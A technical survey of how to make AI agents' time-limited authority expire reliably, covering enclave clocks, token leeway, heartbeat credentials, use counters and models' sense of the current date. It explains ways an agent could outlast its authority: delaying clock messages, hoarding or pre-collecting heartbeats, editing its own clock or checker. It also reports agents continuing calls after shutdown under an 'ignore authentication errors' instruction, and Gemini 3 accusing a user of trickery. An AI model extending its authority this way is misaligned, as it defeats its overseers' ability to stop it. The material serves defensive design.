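An owner could also try to restore an old copy of the server's records, in which an expired lease is still listed as valid. To detect this, the design stores the records on several machines with hardware counters that can only go up. Each change to the records raises a counter, so an old copy has a number that is too low. Updating a counter took about 40 milliseconds. The full set of protections added less than 12% overhead in a test with the database MariaDB, but 43% to 49% in a test of the small replicated database that holds the leases.

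The formal verification covers only the procedure that prevents two copies of the lease database from running on one machine. Fernandez and colleagues leave the trusted clock outside the paper's scope and assume that its error never exceeds `ε`. They write that, in the worst case, the software could query an outside time source whenever it needs the time.

### Clocks that enclaves check together

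*Triad*, by three of the same researchers (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023), proposes a clock of this kind, maintained by a group of enclaves. Each enclave tracks time using its own processor's counter. After an interruption, it requests the time from the others or, if none can supply it, from a remote time server.

Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, built their own version of Triad and found that an attacker can change the speed of an enclave's clock. An enclave measures how fast its counter runs by asking the time server to wait a set period, such as one second, before replying. The messages are encrypted, but an attacker can tell from the timing which replies involved a wait. In one attack, they delayed only the one-second replies, by 100 milliseconds. The enclave counted 1.1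 seconds of ticks as one second, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. A 24-hour lease on that clock would last about 26 hours and 24 minutes. In *A Last-Level Defense*, the same error would exceed an `ε` of 0.1 seconds in just over a second.

Delaying the immediate replies instead made the clock run fast. A Triad enclave adopts another enclave's time if it is later than its own, so one fast clock moved the others forward. An attacker who controls one machine could therefore make agents on other people's machines stop early.

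*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) changes the design so that enclaves compare clocks but never copy one another's time. Each enclave measures the counter's speed over about 100 seconds, so a short delay matters much less. It also repeats its checks with the others at least every 1.5 seconds or so, even if nothing has interrupted it. In an experiment with three enclaves, the clock of the one under attack stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time. That enclave could supply a timestamp only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the others.

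TriHaRd also relies on a newer SGX feature, AEX-Notify, which runs code chosen by the programmer whenever an enclave resumes after an interruption. A program can use it to discard an old time reading and check the time again before acting, which is part of what T-Lease used TSX to do.

TriHaRd needs a majority of the machines to be honest, so using three servers that belong to one customer would not protect the supplier of a month-long agent from that customer.

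### Counters in confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies now offer confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole guest operating system instead of a single program. AMD's version treats the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, as hostile and encrypts the guest's memory with keys the hypervisor never has (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

These machines also have better clocks than SGX enclaves. According to Bettinger and colleagues, the processor in Intel's version, TDX, detects a hypervisor's attempt to shift the guest's time-stamp counter and reports an error when the guest next runs. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps a guest's counter rising steadily even if the hypervisor changes its own. A checker in such a guest can measure a duration without relying on other machines, although the host can still pause the guest between a check and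 an action. The guest still has to get the date from elsewhere.

The protection applies to attacks from outside the guest. Its main weakness with AI agents is that an agent may already have administrator rights inside the confidential virtual machine. TDX prevents even the guest from changing the counter, but such an agent can still set the guest's wall clock or edit a checker running in the same guest.

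Other processors reserve a clock for a small amount of highly privileged software. ARM's TrustZone has a secure counter and timer, though *SoK* warns that attackers who exploit a flaw in the protected software can take control of both. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes enclaves for small devices. These enclaves read a counter that only the most privileged firmware can set. An agent with ordinary administrator rights couldn't change the counter, but faulty or malicious firmware could.

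### Keeping the agent away from the clock

The London booking doesn't need any of this hardware. The user owns the laptop and issued the lease, so has no reason to cheat. The risk is that the agent changes the clock, and the user can guard against this by running the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and the host program outside it. The agent can then have full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. If it sets the date there back ten days, the host program's clock doesn't change, and the program can still shut the virtual machine down at 18:00.

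For this to work, the host program must also keep the travel account's credential and send the booking requests itself. An agent with the credential and its own internet connection could send the credential to a program on another computer, and that program could keep booking after the virtual machine had shut down.

If the machine's owner has a reason to extend the lease, the check should run on a machine the owner doesn't control, such as the issuer's server or the service the agent calls. T-Lease already depends on this to some extent, since its holder has to contact the issuer after every interruption.

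Moving the check to another machine doesn't help if the agent has rights over that machine too. An agent that manages a company's cloud account may be able to change the clock on the server that checks its lease, or redirect that server to a different time source. The company would have to remove those rights from the agent or run the check in an account the agent can't manage.

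## Heartbeats, nonces and counters checked outside the agent

When the check runs on a machine the agent can't control, such as the travel company's server, the agent's own clock no longer matters. But the server receives the user's permission only through the agent, as signed data, and a signature from last month verifies just as well as one from a second ago. The server therefore needs evidence that the permission is fresh, meaning recent enough to rely on.

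### Three proofs of freshness

The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes three kinds of evidence for remote attestation, in which a machine proves to others what software it is running. The methods also work for permissions.

With a timestamp, the issuer signs the current time along with the permission, and the checker compares it with its own clock. This takes only one message, and the checker doesn't have to contact anyone. But the two clocks must roughly agree, and the age limit has to allow for any difference between them. Suppose a service wants to accept permissions up to 60 seconds old, and its clock may differ from the issuer's by five seconds. It must set the limit to 65 seconds, or it will reject some good permissions when its clock is ahead. With that limit, it will accept a permission that is 70 seconds old if its clock is five seconds behind.

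With a nonce, the checker sends the issuer a random number, and the issuer signs it together with the permission. The checker counts time from when it sent the nonce, so its clock only has to measure elapsed time. But the checker also needs a live connection to the issuer, an extra round trip, and a record of each nonce until the reply arrives. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the IETF warns that the signed content may be much older.

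With an epoch ID, a distributor sends a new identifier to everyone at regular intervals. The issuer puts the latest one in the permission, and the checker compares it with the latest one it received. Only the distributor needs a clock. Identifiers don't reach everyone at the same moment, so the checker usually accepts the last few. The identifiers can be random strings, since nobody has to calculate a time from them.

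| Proof | Clock the checker needs | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | wall clock close to the issuer's | nothing from the network |
| Nonce | elapsed time only | a reply from the issuer |
| Epoch ID | none | prompt delivery of every new ID |

An attacker who blocks new epoch IDs keeps the checker in a past epoch, so an old permission still matches. Transport software can detect missing or reordered IDs, but the IETF notes that detection doesn't stop an attacker from delaying them.

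Designers can also combine nonces with timestamps. If the issuer and checker have reliable clocks that show different times, they can measure the difference in one exchange with a nonce, then use timestamps in later messages.

### Leeway in web tokens

Most web credentials rely on timestamps. *RFC 7519* (Jones, 2015) defines a common format, the JSON Web Token. Its optional fields include `exp` (the expiry time), `nbf` (the time before which the token isn't valid) and `iat` (the time of issue). A server must refuse a token at or after `exp`, but the standard allows leeway for clock skew, "usually no more than a few minutes". A token module for the website software Drupal allows 300 seconds by default on all three fields.

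As with certificates, leeway at the start of a token's life stops a server with a slightly slow clock from rejecting new tokens. A comment on the OpenID Connect login standard, *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, points out that the standard mentions leeway for a token's expiry time (`exp`) but not for its issue time (`iat`). In the OpenID Foundation's *Require servers to allow for clock skew*, a working group discusses requiring servers to accept tokens dated seconds or minutes in the future.

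Leeway at the end of a token's life extends the agent's authority. Five minutes of leeway lengthens a 24-hour token's life by about 0.3% and a ten-minute token's by 50%, and it makes a one-minute token last six minutes. Leeway also adds to any error in the server's clock. If the clock is five minutes slow and the leeway is five minutes, a token that expires at 18:00 works until 18:10.

Leeway on `exp` lets a server accept a token after it expires, which is the reverse of the safe rule for a lease, where a checker that is unsure of the time stops early. An issuer who knows that a server allows five minutes of leeway can write 17:55 instead of 18:00, but a server without leeway then stops five minutes too soon. For agents, it would be better to allow leeway on `nbf` and `iat` and none on `exp`. Jones's rules permit this because all leeway is optional.

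### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Very short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can act after its authority should have ended, but the issuer has to replace them constantly. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a long-lived credential that works only with a recent heartbeat, a message the issuer sends at regular intervals.

The design addresses agents that create other agents. In Deochake's example, an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) has 50 sub-agents patching software, each with a one-hour token. The orchestrator starts introducing security flaws and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep working until their tokens expire. Here, the orchestrator is the issuer, a sub-agent is the holder, and the service the sub-agent calls is the checker.

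The protocol works as follows:

1. The orchestrator creates a key for each sub-agent and a credential that names the orchestrator's heartbeat key. Each service stores the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. Every `Δh` seconds, the orchestrator divides the current time by `Δh`, drops the remainder and signs the result, which Deochake calls the epoch. The signed epoch is the heartbeat, a message of about 168 bytes.
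3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a nonce. The sub-agent signs the nonce together with a recent heartbeat.
4. The service works out the current epoch from its own clock. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than `W_max / Δh` epochs old, if either signature is wrong, or if the heartbeat belongs to a different orchestrator.

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every ten seconds. With a `W_max` of 30 seconds, a heartbeat can be up to three epochs old.

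Deochake's "epoch" is a rounded timestamp that the service calculates from a clock, so it isn't an epoch ID in the IETF's sense. The nonce proves that the sub-agent signed the request just now, but the heartbeat inside the request could be old.

To end the sub-agents' authority, the orchestrator only has to stop. Suppose the operator shuts it down at time `t_r`. Its last heartbeat has epoch `e`, where `e × Δh` is no later than `t_r`. The service accepts this heartbeat until its own epoch passes `e + W_max / Δh`, so its clock must show less than:

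`(e + W_max/Δh + 1) × Δh = e × Δh + W_max + Δh ≤ t_r + W_max + Δh`

If the service's clock is up to `ε` behind the orchestrator's, it reaches that reading up to `ε` later. The sub-agent's authority therefore ends within this time of the shutdown:

`W_max + Δh + ε`

With `W_max` = 30, `Δh` = 10 and `ε` = 1, the limit is 41 seconds. If the orchestrator sends a heartbeat at 18:00:00 and shuts down immediately, a service whose clock is one second slow accepts that heartbeat until 18:00:41. If the orchestrator shuts down at 18:00:09, the same heartbeat expires at 18:00:41, 32 seconds after the shutdown.

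The London lease could work this way too. The user's server would count 24 hours on its own monotonic clock and then stop sending heartbeats, and every service would refuse the agent within 41 seconds. The airline and the hotel would have to support the protocol. A heartbeat also shows only that the issuer's program is running, not that the user still consents. If the orchestrator misbehaves unnoticed, its heartbeats continue, and Deochake leaves detection to other monitoring.

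### What happens when the checker's clock is slow

Deochake tested the protocol with the service's clock set anywhere from 50 seconds slow to 90 seconds fast. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older, so it ends authority early. A slow clock extends it:

| Service's clock is slow by | Measured time to refusal | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| 10 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| 30 s | 70 s | 70 s |
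| 45 s | 80 s | 85 s |

The measured times are all multiples of ten seconds, so the test presumably moved forward one epoch at a time.

Deochake also reports that services refused heartbeats that seemed to come from the future, but the algorithm printed in the paper doesn't do this. It refuses a heartbeat only if the current epoch minus the heartbeat's epoch is more than three, and that difference is negative for a heartbeat from the future. If the service's clock were, say, 30 seconds slow, the version Deochake describes would refuse new heartbeats that the printed algorithm would accept.

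Under the printed algorithm, the service accepts each heartbeat for 70 seconds after the orchestrator signs it. Nobody notices the problem while the orchestrator is running.

The version in the experiments treats the same heartbeat as coming from the future. If the orchestrator signs it at 18:00:00, when the service's clock shows 17:59:30, the service refuses it until its own clock reaches 18:00:00. An agent that always presents its newest heartbeat is refused for as long as the orchestrator is running, because that heartbeat is always three epochs ahead. If the orchestrator stops just after 18:00:00, the agent gets no newer heartbeat, and the service's clock catches up with the last one. The service then accepts the agent from 18:00:30 until 18:01:10 by the orchestrator's clock, so the agent has access only after the shutdown.

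An agent that saves its heartbeats can avoid the refusals by presenting one that is three epochs old, so the extra check doesn't shorten the 70 seconds. It mainly makes the fault visible, because honest agents lose access and someone investigates.

The check is still essential because without it, a sub-agent could use a stop order to keep working. An orchestrator can order its sub-agents to stop immediately by broadcasting a heartbeat with the epoch 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in the field. If the orchestrator signs this like any other heartbeat, a service that runs the printed algorithm with ordinary signed arithmetic will never reject it as too old. A sub-agent could then attach it to every request until its underlying credential expired, which Deochake suggests could be after 24 hours.

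Rejecting heartbeats dated in the future doesn't help if a sub-agent holds them until they become valid. To cover network failures, Deochake lets the orchestrator sign some heartbeats in advance. If a sub-agent has three spare heartbeats when the orchestrator stops at 18:00:00, the last is for 18:00:30 and works until 18:01:10, so 30 seconds of spare heartbeats add 30 seconds to the limit. Deochake says that operators can still invalidate them by replacing the heartbeat key, but then a message has to reach every service.

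An orchestrator that has gone wrong could do this on a larger scale. Deochake keeps the signing key in an enclave so a compromised orchestrator can't copy it. But the orchestrator doesn't need a copy if it can choose the time the enclave signs, and most enclaves get the time from outside. With administrator rights, it could set its machine's clock forward repeatedly, collect a day's heartbeats and hand them to its sub-agents before anyone shut it down. The 41-second limit holds only if the orchestrator can't do this.

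It also assumes an attacker who controls the network but can't move the clocks by more than `ε`. Those assumptions are compatible only if the services authenticate their network time. An attacker who sets a service's clock back by 16 minutes keeps each heartbeat valid for 16 minutes longer. Even without an attacker, the protocol can't work offline indefinitely, as Deochake's threat model implies. With ordinary clock drift, a service without network time would be off by about 30 seconds after 17 days.

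### Lost heartbeats and false refusals

An agent also loses its authority if the heartbeats don't arrive. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 epochs, with the network dropping heartbeats at random. When 10% were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Deochake explains that a sub-agent must miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused, but the chance of that is 0.1^4, or 0.01%, which is one fifteenth of the simulated rate.

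Four losses in a row can't be the main cause. At 1% loss, no sub-agent lost more than one heartbeat in succession, yet there were still some refusals. A likelier cause is that each sub-agent started without a heartbeat, so one that missed its first had nothing to present. On that assumption, the expected number of refusals in 10,000 attempts at loss rate `p` is:

`100p + 100p² + 100p³ + 9,700p⁴`

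| Heartbeats lost | Refusals reported | Four losses in a row | Including missed first heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | almost zero | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 0.81% | 1.20% |

The same reasoning gives 1.09% for a `W_max` of ten seconds at 10% loss, and Deochake reports 1.11%. If the reasoning is right, the orchestrator could prevent most refusals at 10% loss by supplying a heartbeat with each credential.

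Real networks often lose many messages together. With the recommended settings, every sub-agent stops after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. A pause of a few minutes is usually harmless for a booking agent.

### The trial with working agents

Deochake also tested the protocol on five agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and made continuous tool calls in a sandbox. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds after their orchestrator shut down, and the tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they stopped after 48 calls and 11.9 seconds, within the 20-second limit calculated for this trial.

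The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so they could make about 160 calls in the 40 seconds that the recommended settings allow. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the calls do. A sub-agent would probably not finish booking a hotel in that time, but it could delete many files.

In another test, an agent received an instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only safeguard was a set of safety rules in the agent's own software, it made 20 more calls after the shutdown. When the service required heartbeats, it refused all ten of the agent's attempts. This supports putting the check outside the agent, since the instruction changed the model's behaviour but couldn't produce a valid heartbeat.

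Deochake's headline comparisons are more generous to heartbeats. A chart shows 175 calls after shutdown for ordinary tokens and zero for heartbeats, but the zero excludes the 48 calls the five agents made between shutdown and the expiry of the last heartbeat. The claimed 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold.

Deochake shut down the head of a four-level group of 49 agents, and the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds. However, the algorithm as printed checks only one parent's heartbeat. If services used it in that form, a mid-level agent that kept running could keep its own sub-agents working after the head had stopped. To prevent this, services would need to check a heartbeat from every level above the caller.

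### A counter instead of a clock

For services whose clocks may be far off, Deochake offers a version without a clock. The orchestrator numbers its heartbeats, and the service remembers the last number it accepted, `s_last`. It accepts a new number `s` only if:

`s > s_last` and `s − s_last ≤ k`

Deochake gives a limit of 30 seconds after shutdown for `k` = 3 and a heartbeat every ten seconds, if heartbeats arrive in order. In tests, the service accepted a gap of three, rejected a gap of four and any old or repeated numbers, and worked when its clock was 45 seconds off.

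None of these tests stops a sub-agent from saving heartbeats and using them later. Suppose the service last accepted number 100, and the orchestrator sends the sub-agent 101, 102 and 103 before the operator shuts the orchestrator down. A week later the sub-agent presents 101, and the service accepts it because it is higher than 100 and only one step ahead. The sub-agent can then use 102 and 103 whenever it likes. In-order delivery doesn't prevent this, because the sub-agent itself delivers the heartbeats to the service. Only the expiry time of the underlying credential would stop it, and checking that requires a clock.

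The rule also penalises honest agents. If a sub-agent makes no calls for 40 seconds and then presents its newest heartbeat, number 104, the service refuses it because it is four steps ahead. The service will refuse every later heartbeat too, since each is even further ahead. A sub-agent that had hoarded number 101 could use it to regain access. Each heartbeat also works for only one call to a service, but the agents in the trial each made about eight calls every ten seconds.

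The limit `k` restricts the number of unused heartbeats, not elapsed time. A counter shows that one event came after another, as fencing tokens do for successive lease holders. When the orchestrator stops, no further events occur, so the counter stays at 100 however long the orchestrator is stopped.

The service needs a timer, but not the date, to measure silence. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for monitoring groups of agents, uses such a timer. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks it unreachable if nothing arrives for 2.5 times that interval, or 25 seconds for a ten-second heartbeat. This tolerates one lost message. These heartbeats show that the agent is running, but an orchestrator could similarly send heartbeats directly to a service, which could refuse the orchestrator's sub-agents after 25 seconds of silence.

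An attacker on the network could still prolong the sub-agents' authority by delaying those heartbeats, and a nonce prevents this. The service sends the orchestrator a nonce every ten seconds and treats each signed reply as valid for 30 seconds from when it sent the nonce. The orchestrator can't sign after it shuts down, so the service must have sent the last signed nonce before the shutdown. The sub-agents' authority therefore ends within 30 seconds of the shutdown, apart from a tiny error for clock drift. This method doesn't use a wall clock, but the service must be able to reach the orchestrator, the dependence that Deochake set out to remove.

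### Limits on the number of actions

Counters are better suited to limiting how much an agent does. The user could authorise two flights, one hotel booking and four car journeys, and the travel company's server could enforce these limits without knowing the time.

Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an action if the issuer gives it a new token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to make one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the issuer creates a new single-use token, and the agent transfers another $500 without using either token twice. The researchers ran models from three families through 10,152 simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents often repeated calls in this way.

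Their remedy, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's confirmation instead of the token. A permanent record lists the exact action, the confirmation and the number of uses allowed, and a request for another token finds the same record. Each use goes through three steps:

1. The issuer records the use as issued.
2. Before the agent acts, the record changes to prepared. Only one request can make this change, and it receives a key that identifies the use.
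3. The tool performs the action and returns the key, and the record changes to committed.

If a crash occurs between preparation and commitment, the software retries with the same key. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of making a second payment, but services that ignore such keys may still pay twice. The record must also survive crashes, and it must be impossible to replace it with an older copy. Xu and colleagues got the same protection from an ordinary server-side ledger, so the record matters more than the token format.

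Limits on use have to carry over when an agent delegates. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token includes both an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, and a token made from it can't have a later expiry or a higher maximum. That rule alone would let an agent with ten calls create two sub-agents with ten calls each. CapLease prevents this by deducting a sub-agent's share from its parent's allowance.

A use limit doesn't expire. If the booking agent has bought only one of its two flights by 18:00, it can still buy the other at 18:15, or at any later time until someone cancels the permission. The count does limit the damage from a late action, because the agent can buy one more ticket but not ten. Adding an expiry time also limits how long the agent can cause that damage.

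### Time in the Delegation Receipt draft

In *Agent Delegation Receipts*, a draft submitted to the IETF in June, Nelson (2026) tries to take the time from a source that neither the agent nor its operator controls. The user signs a receipt that lists the permitted actions and a time window, from `notBefore` to `notAfter`. A public log records the receipt, and a service called a timestamp authority signs the time at which it received the entry. Nelson forbids using the client's clock to validate receipts, so that an agent can't extend its authority by changing the time on its machine.

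A dated log entry proves when a permission began. The checker also needs the current time to tell whether the permission has ended, and the draft's rules for deciding this conflict with each other. Suppose the log dates the London receipt at 18:00 on 5 December, the receipt's `notAfter` is 18:00 on 6 December, and the agent tries to book a hotel at 18:03 that day.

| Part of the draft | What the checker compares with the window | Result at 18:03 |
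|---|---|---|
| Short list of checks | the log's timestamp | allowed, if this is the receipt's own entry |
| Full algorithm | `NOW()`, with no tolerance | refused |
| Rules on timestamps | local clock, with up to 300 seconds' tolerance | allowed until 18:05 |

Under the first rule in the table, the receipt never expires, because the date of its log entry never changes. The rule would work if the checker got a new timestamp before allowing each action. Nelson requires a timestamp in the log entry for every action, but the checks don't clearly require the checker to get it before allowing the action. The full algorithm doesn't specify where `NOW()` comes from, so a programmer could easily use the local clock that Nelson wants to avoid.

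The full algorithm also refuses any receipt that it has already processed in the same session. Read literally, this rule makes every receipt single-use, so the agent could book a flight but not the hotel. Elsewhere in the draft, Nelson says the check blocks only simultaneous use.

A checker working offline skips the list of cancelled receipts but still applies the time window. Only the window can then end the permission, so an error in the clock is more serious. An issuer can rule out offline checking for an important receipt.

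An earlier version of *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), dated May, limits a session to 25 hours by default. It forbids the agent to act if the timestamp authority is unreachable and the receipt has only a local time, even if the operator accepts the risk.

Both versions rely on the agent to run the checks. Nelson recognises that a compromised agent could run them and ignore the results, so the May version adds an enclave and a check in the operating system's kernel, which is meant to block forbidden actions whatever the agent does. Nelson's implementation at that point still simulated the enclave's hardware proof in software.

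## What date a language model believes it is

A time limit that a user mentions only in conversation works only if the model knows today's date.

A trained model can't keep time because using it doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. They are the same in December as they were in June. If the input doesn't state the date, the model can only estimate it from its training data, which contains little or nothing from after a certain date, the training cutoff. A model "believes" it is 2024 in the sense that its output fits that year.

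### Where a stated date comes from

Whether the input includes a date depends on the product. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked Google's Gemini questions such as "What time is it now?" through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use, and found that developers had to include the current time in their requests. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and mobile apps give its Claude models the date at the start of every conversation, in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's first message). These prompts don't apply to the API, so a developer building a booking agent on Claude should supply the date.

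OpenAI includes the current date in a hidden system prompt when developers use GPT-5 through the API. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked the model for the date without supplying it and got the right answer. With an added system prompt telling it to speak French, the model gave the right date in French, so the developer's prompt hadn't replaced the hidden one.

Models that anyone can download usually come with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges each request into the form the model expects. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always from the clock of the machine running the template. IBM's and Mistral's templates leave the date out if the developer writes a system prompt. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 inserts a fixed date unless the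 developer supplies one.

If the machine's clock is wrong, so is the date the model receives. Most of these dates also lack a time. A model that knows only that it is 6 December can't tell whether an 18:00 deadline that day has passed.

### Why the guess favours late action

A language model's training cutoff is always in the past, so a model that uses it as the current date will treat authority that has expired since then as still valid.

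Suppose the user approves the London booking on 5 December 2026, with a deadline of 18:00 UTC the next day. The model's cutoff is the end of January 2026 and its input doesn't state the current date. If it assumes it is still January, the deadline appears to be ten months away. The assumed date doesn't move, so the deadline will still appear ten months away on 7 December and in the following March, and the model will never conclude that its authority has ended.

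The gap depends on the model's age. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for several Claude models, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a more recent one for Claude Opus 5. Google gives the cutoff for Gemini 3 in its advice to developers. Counting from the end of the cutoff month:

| Model | Training cutoff | Gap on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 6 months |
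| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 16 months |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 22 months |

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, about two months after its cutoff. Even that gap is about 60 times as long as a 24-hour lease, so more frequent training doesn't solve the problem.

The assumed date can also be earlier than the published cutoff. In September 2025, Willison asked Nano Banana, Google's image model, about events in December 2024. The reply described that date as in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. This may be because a model can have more than one cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates where models' knowledge ends, found several partial cutoffs in some models, perhaps from different stages of training.

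A model could also make the opposite mistake and stop before its authority expires. For example, it might reason that people use models long after the training cutoff, add two years to the cutoff date and wrongly conclude that its authority has lapsed. This happens only if its estimate is later than the true date, whereas a model that makes no adjustment always estimates too early a date.

Dates in a conversation can reduce the error. If the user's approval is dated 5 December 2026, the present can't be earlier than that, assuming the date is right. A model that reasons this way avoids the ten-month error and only needs to know how long ago the approval was. But it must accept the date as genuine, and some models have failed to do so.

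### The year in a model's grammar

Research on models' sense of time began by testing their factual knowledge. *Set the Clock* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that models tend to answer from knowledge older than their training cutoff, and used fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to align their answers with a chosen year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of restricting a model to an earlier date with a question about when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because its training data includes the postponement.

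More recently, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured in two ways what year a model treats as the current year.

One measure uses verb tense. The researchers gave a model the opening words "In 1960 there" and recorded how likely it was to continue with "was" or "were" and how likely with "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years. A model should favour the past tense for 1960 and the present or future for 2040, and the changeover shows where it places the present. They call this the associative current year:

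`associative year = first year y for which P(past tense | y) < P(present or future tense | y)`

English often uses the present tense for future events ("In 2030 there is an election"), so the researchers counted present and future together.

The other measure, the declarative current year, is the year the model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year, and averaged the model's most likely answers.

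Base models have been through pre-training (the initial training on a very large body of text) but not fine-tuning. In 13 of them, the year implied by the tense test differed from the year of the pre-training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or about 10 months. An older method, which looks for the period whose text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. For eight models, the tense test gave a year before the cutoff year, which is the kind of error that makes authority last too long. It gave the cutoff year for four models and a later year for one.

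The tense-implied year comes from the training text. The Allen Institute for AI pre-trains its open OLMo 2 models in two stages with different data. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion-parameter model. Counts of how often each tense appeared with each year in the text shifted in the same direction.

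The year a model states as the present becomes consistent later, during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011 and varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples, it gave 2023 every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy on data without any years. It consistently answered 2021, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree. When they instead added a constant to every year in the fine-tuning data, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount. A developer who fine-tunes a model on old conversations may therefore cause it to state an outdated year.

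Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. A model that infers the date from the latest news it knows may therefore place the present years before its own cutoff.

### Attempts to change the year

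A host program normally corrects a model's idea of the date by stating the date in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on the smaller OLMo 2 model, using system prompts that named each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. When asked for the year, a version they had fine-tuned with this kind of system prompt gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases and was off by 0.45 years on average. Without that fine-tuning, the model was right in 50.7% of cases.

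The tense-implied year matched the target in six of the 351 cases (1.7%). It stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt.

The researchers also tried to move the year by changing the model's parameters. They used the fine-tuning data with shifted years, and separately they edited a small part of the model directly, once to change the stated year and once to change the link between years and tenses. They tested eight target years, including these two:

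| Method | Target 2005: stated year | Target 2005: tense-implied year | Target 2041: stated year | Target 2041: tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Edit to the stated year | 2005 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit to the tenses | 2023 | 1999 | 2023 | 2041 |

Fine-tuning brought the year the model stated to within a year of all eight targets, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only one target, 2029. Editing the tenses brought the implied year within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. None of the methods reliably moved both years.

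The two measures seem to depend on different parts of the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a pattern in the internal processing of the year's last digits controlled the verb's tense. Replacing this pattern with the one for another year changed the verb to match that year. They found no consistent location for the stated year, because the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

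Other models gave mixed results when the prompt included the year. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and the tenses it used implied the right year for 53.3% of targets, the highest share of any model tested. Larger models were not always better at adopting the date in the prompt. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 stated the right year in 98.6% of cases, but the 27-billion-parameter version did so in only 29.6%.

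### What the study implies for a deadline

An agent that reads "the time is 18:03 on 6 December 2026" and "authority ends at 18:00 on 6 December 2026" can compare the two times without knowing what year its verb tenses imply. The closest thing the experiment measured is the year a model states, which a prompt can usually change in a suitably trained model. The experiment didn't test whether models can compare two given times, so its verb tense result isn't evidence that they fail to.

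Most of the 351 target years are also irrelevant to an agent, which only has to accept a date a few months or years after its cutoff. The most realistic of the eight targets that the researchers report individually is 2029, six years after the model's cutoff. With 2029 in the prompt, the stated year and the tense-implied year were both 2029.

The models in the study were small. Most attempts to change the year used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest had 27 billion. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their developers train them to use information from the prompt. The study also measures whole years, so it can't show whether a model would notice that a deadline passed three minutes ago.

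The tense result matters more when nobody asks the model to compare dates. An agent on a long task often writes notes for its own later use. If it writes after 6 December that the user's permission "will run until 6 December", it may later read the note and treat the permission as current. No experiment has shown an agent doing this, but a model that can state the correct date when asked may still write as if it were an earlier one. It is safer for the host program to compare the dates and put the result in the prompt ("your authority ended three minutes ago") than to supply the date and rely on the model to apply it.

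### Models that rejected the true date

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model repeatedly insisted the year was 2024, even after Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025. In a post quoted by van Adrichem and colleagues, Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

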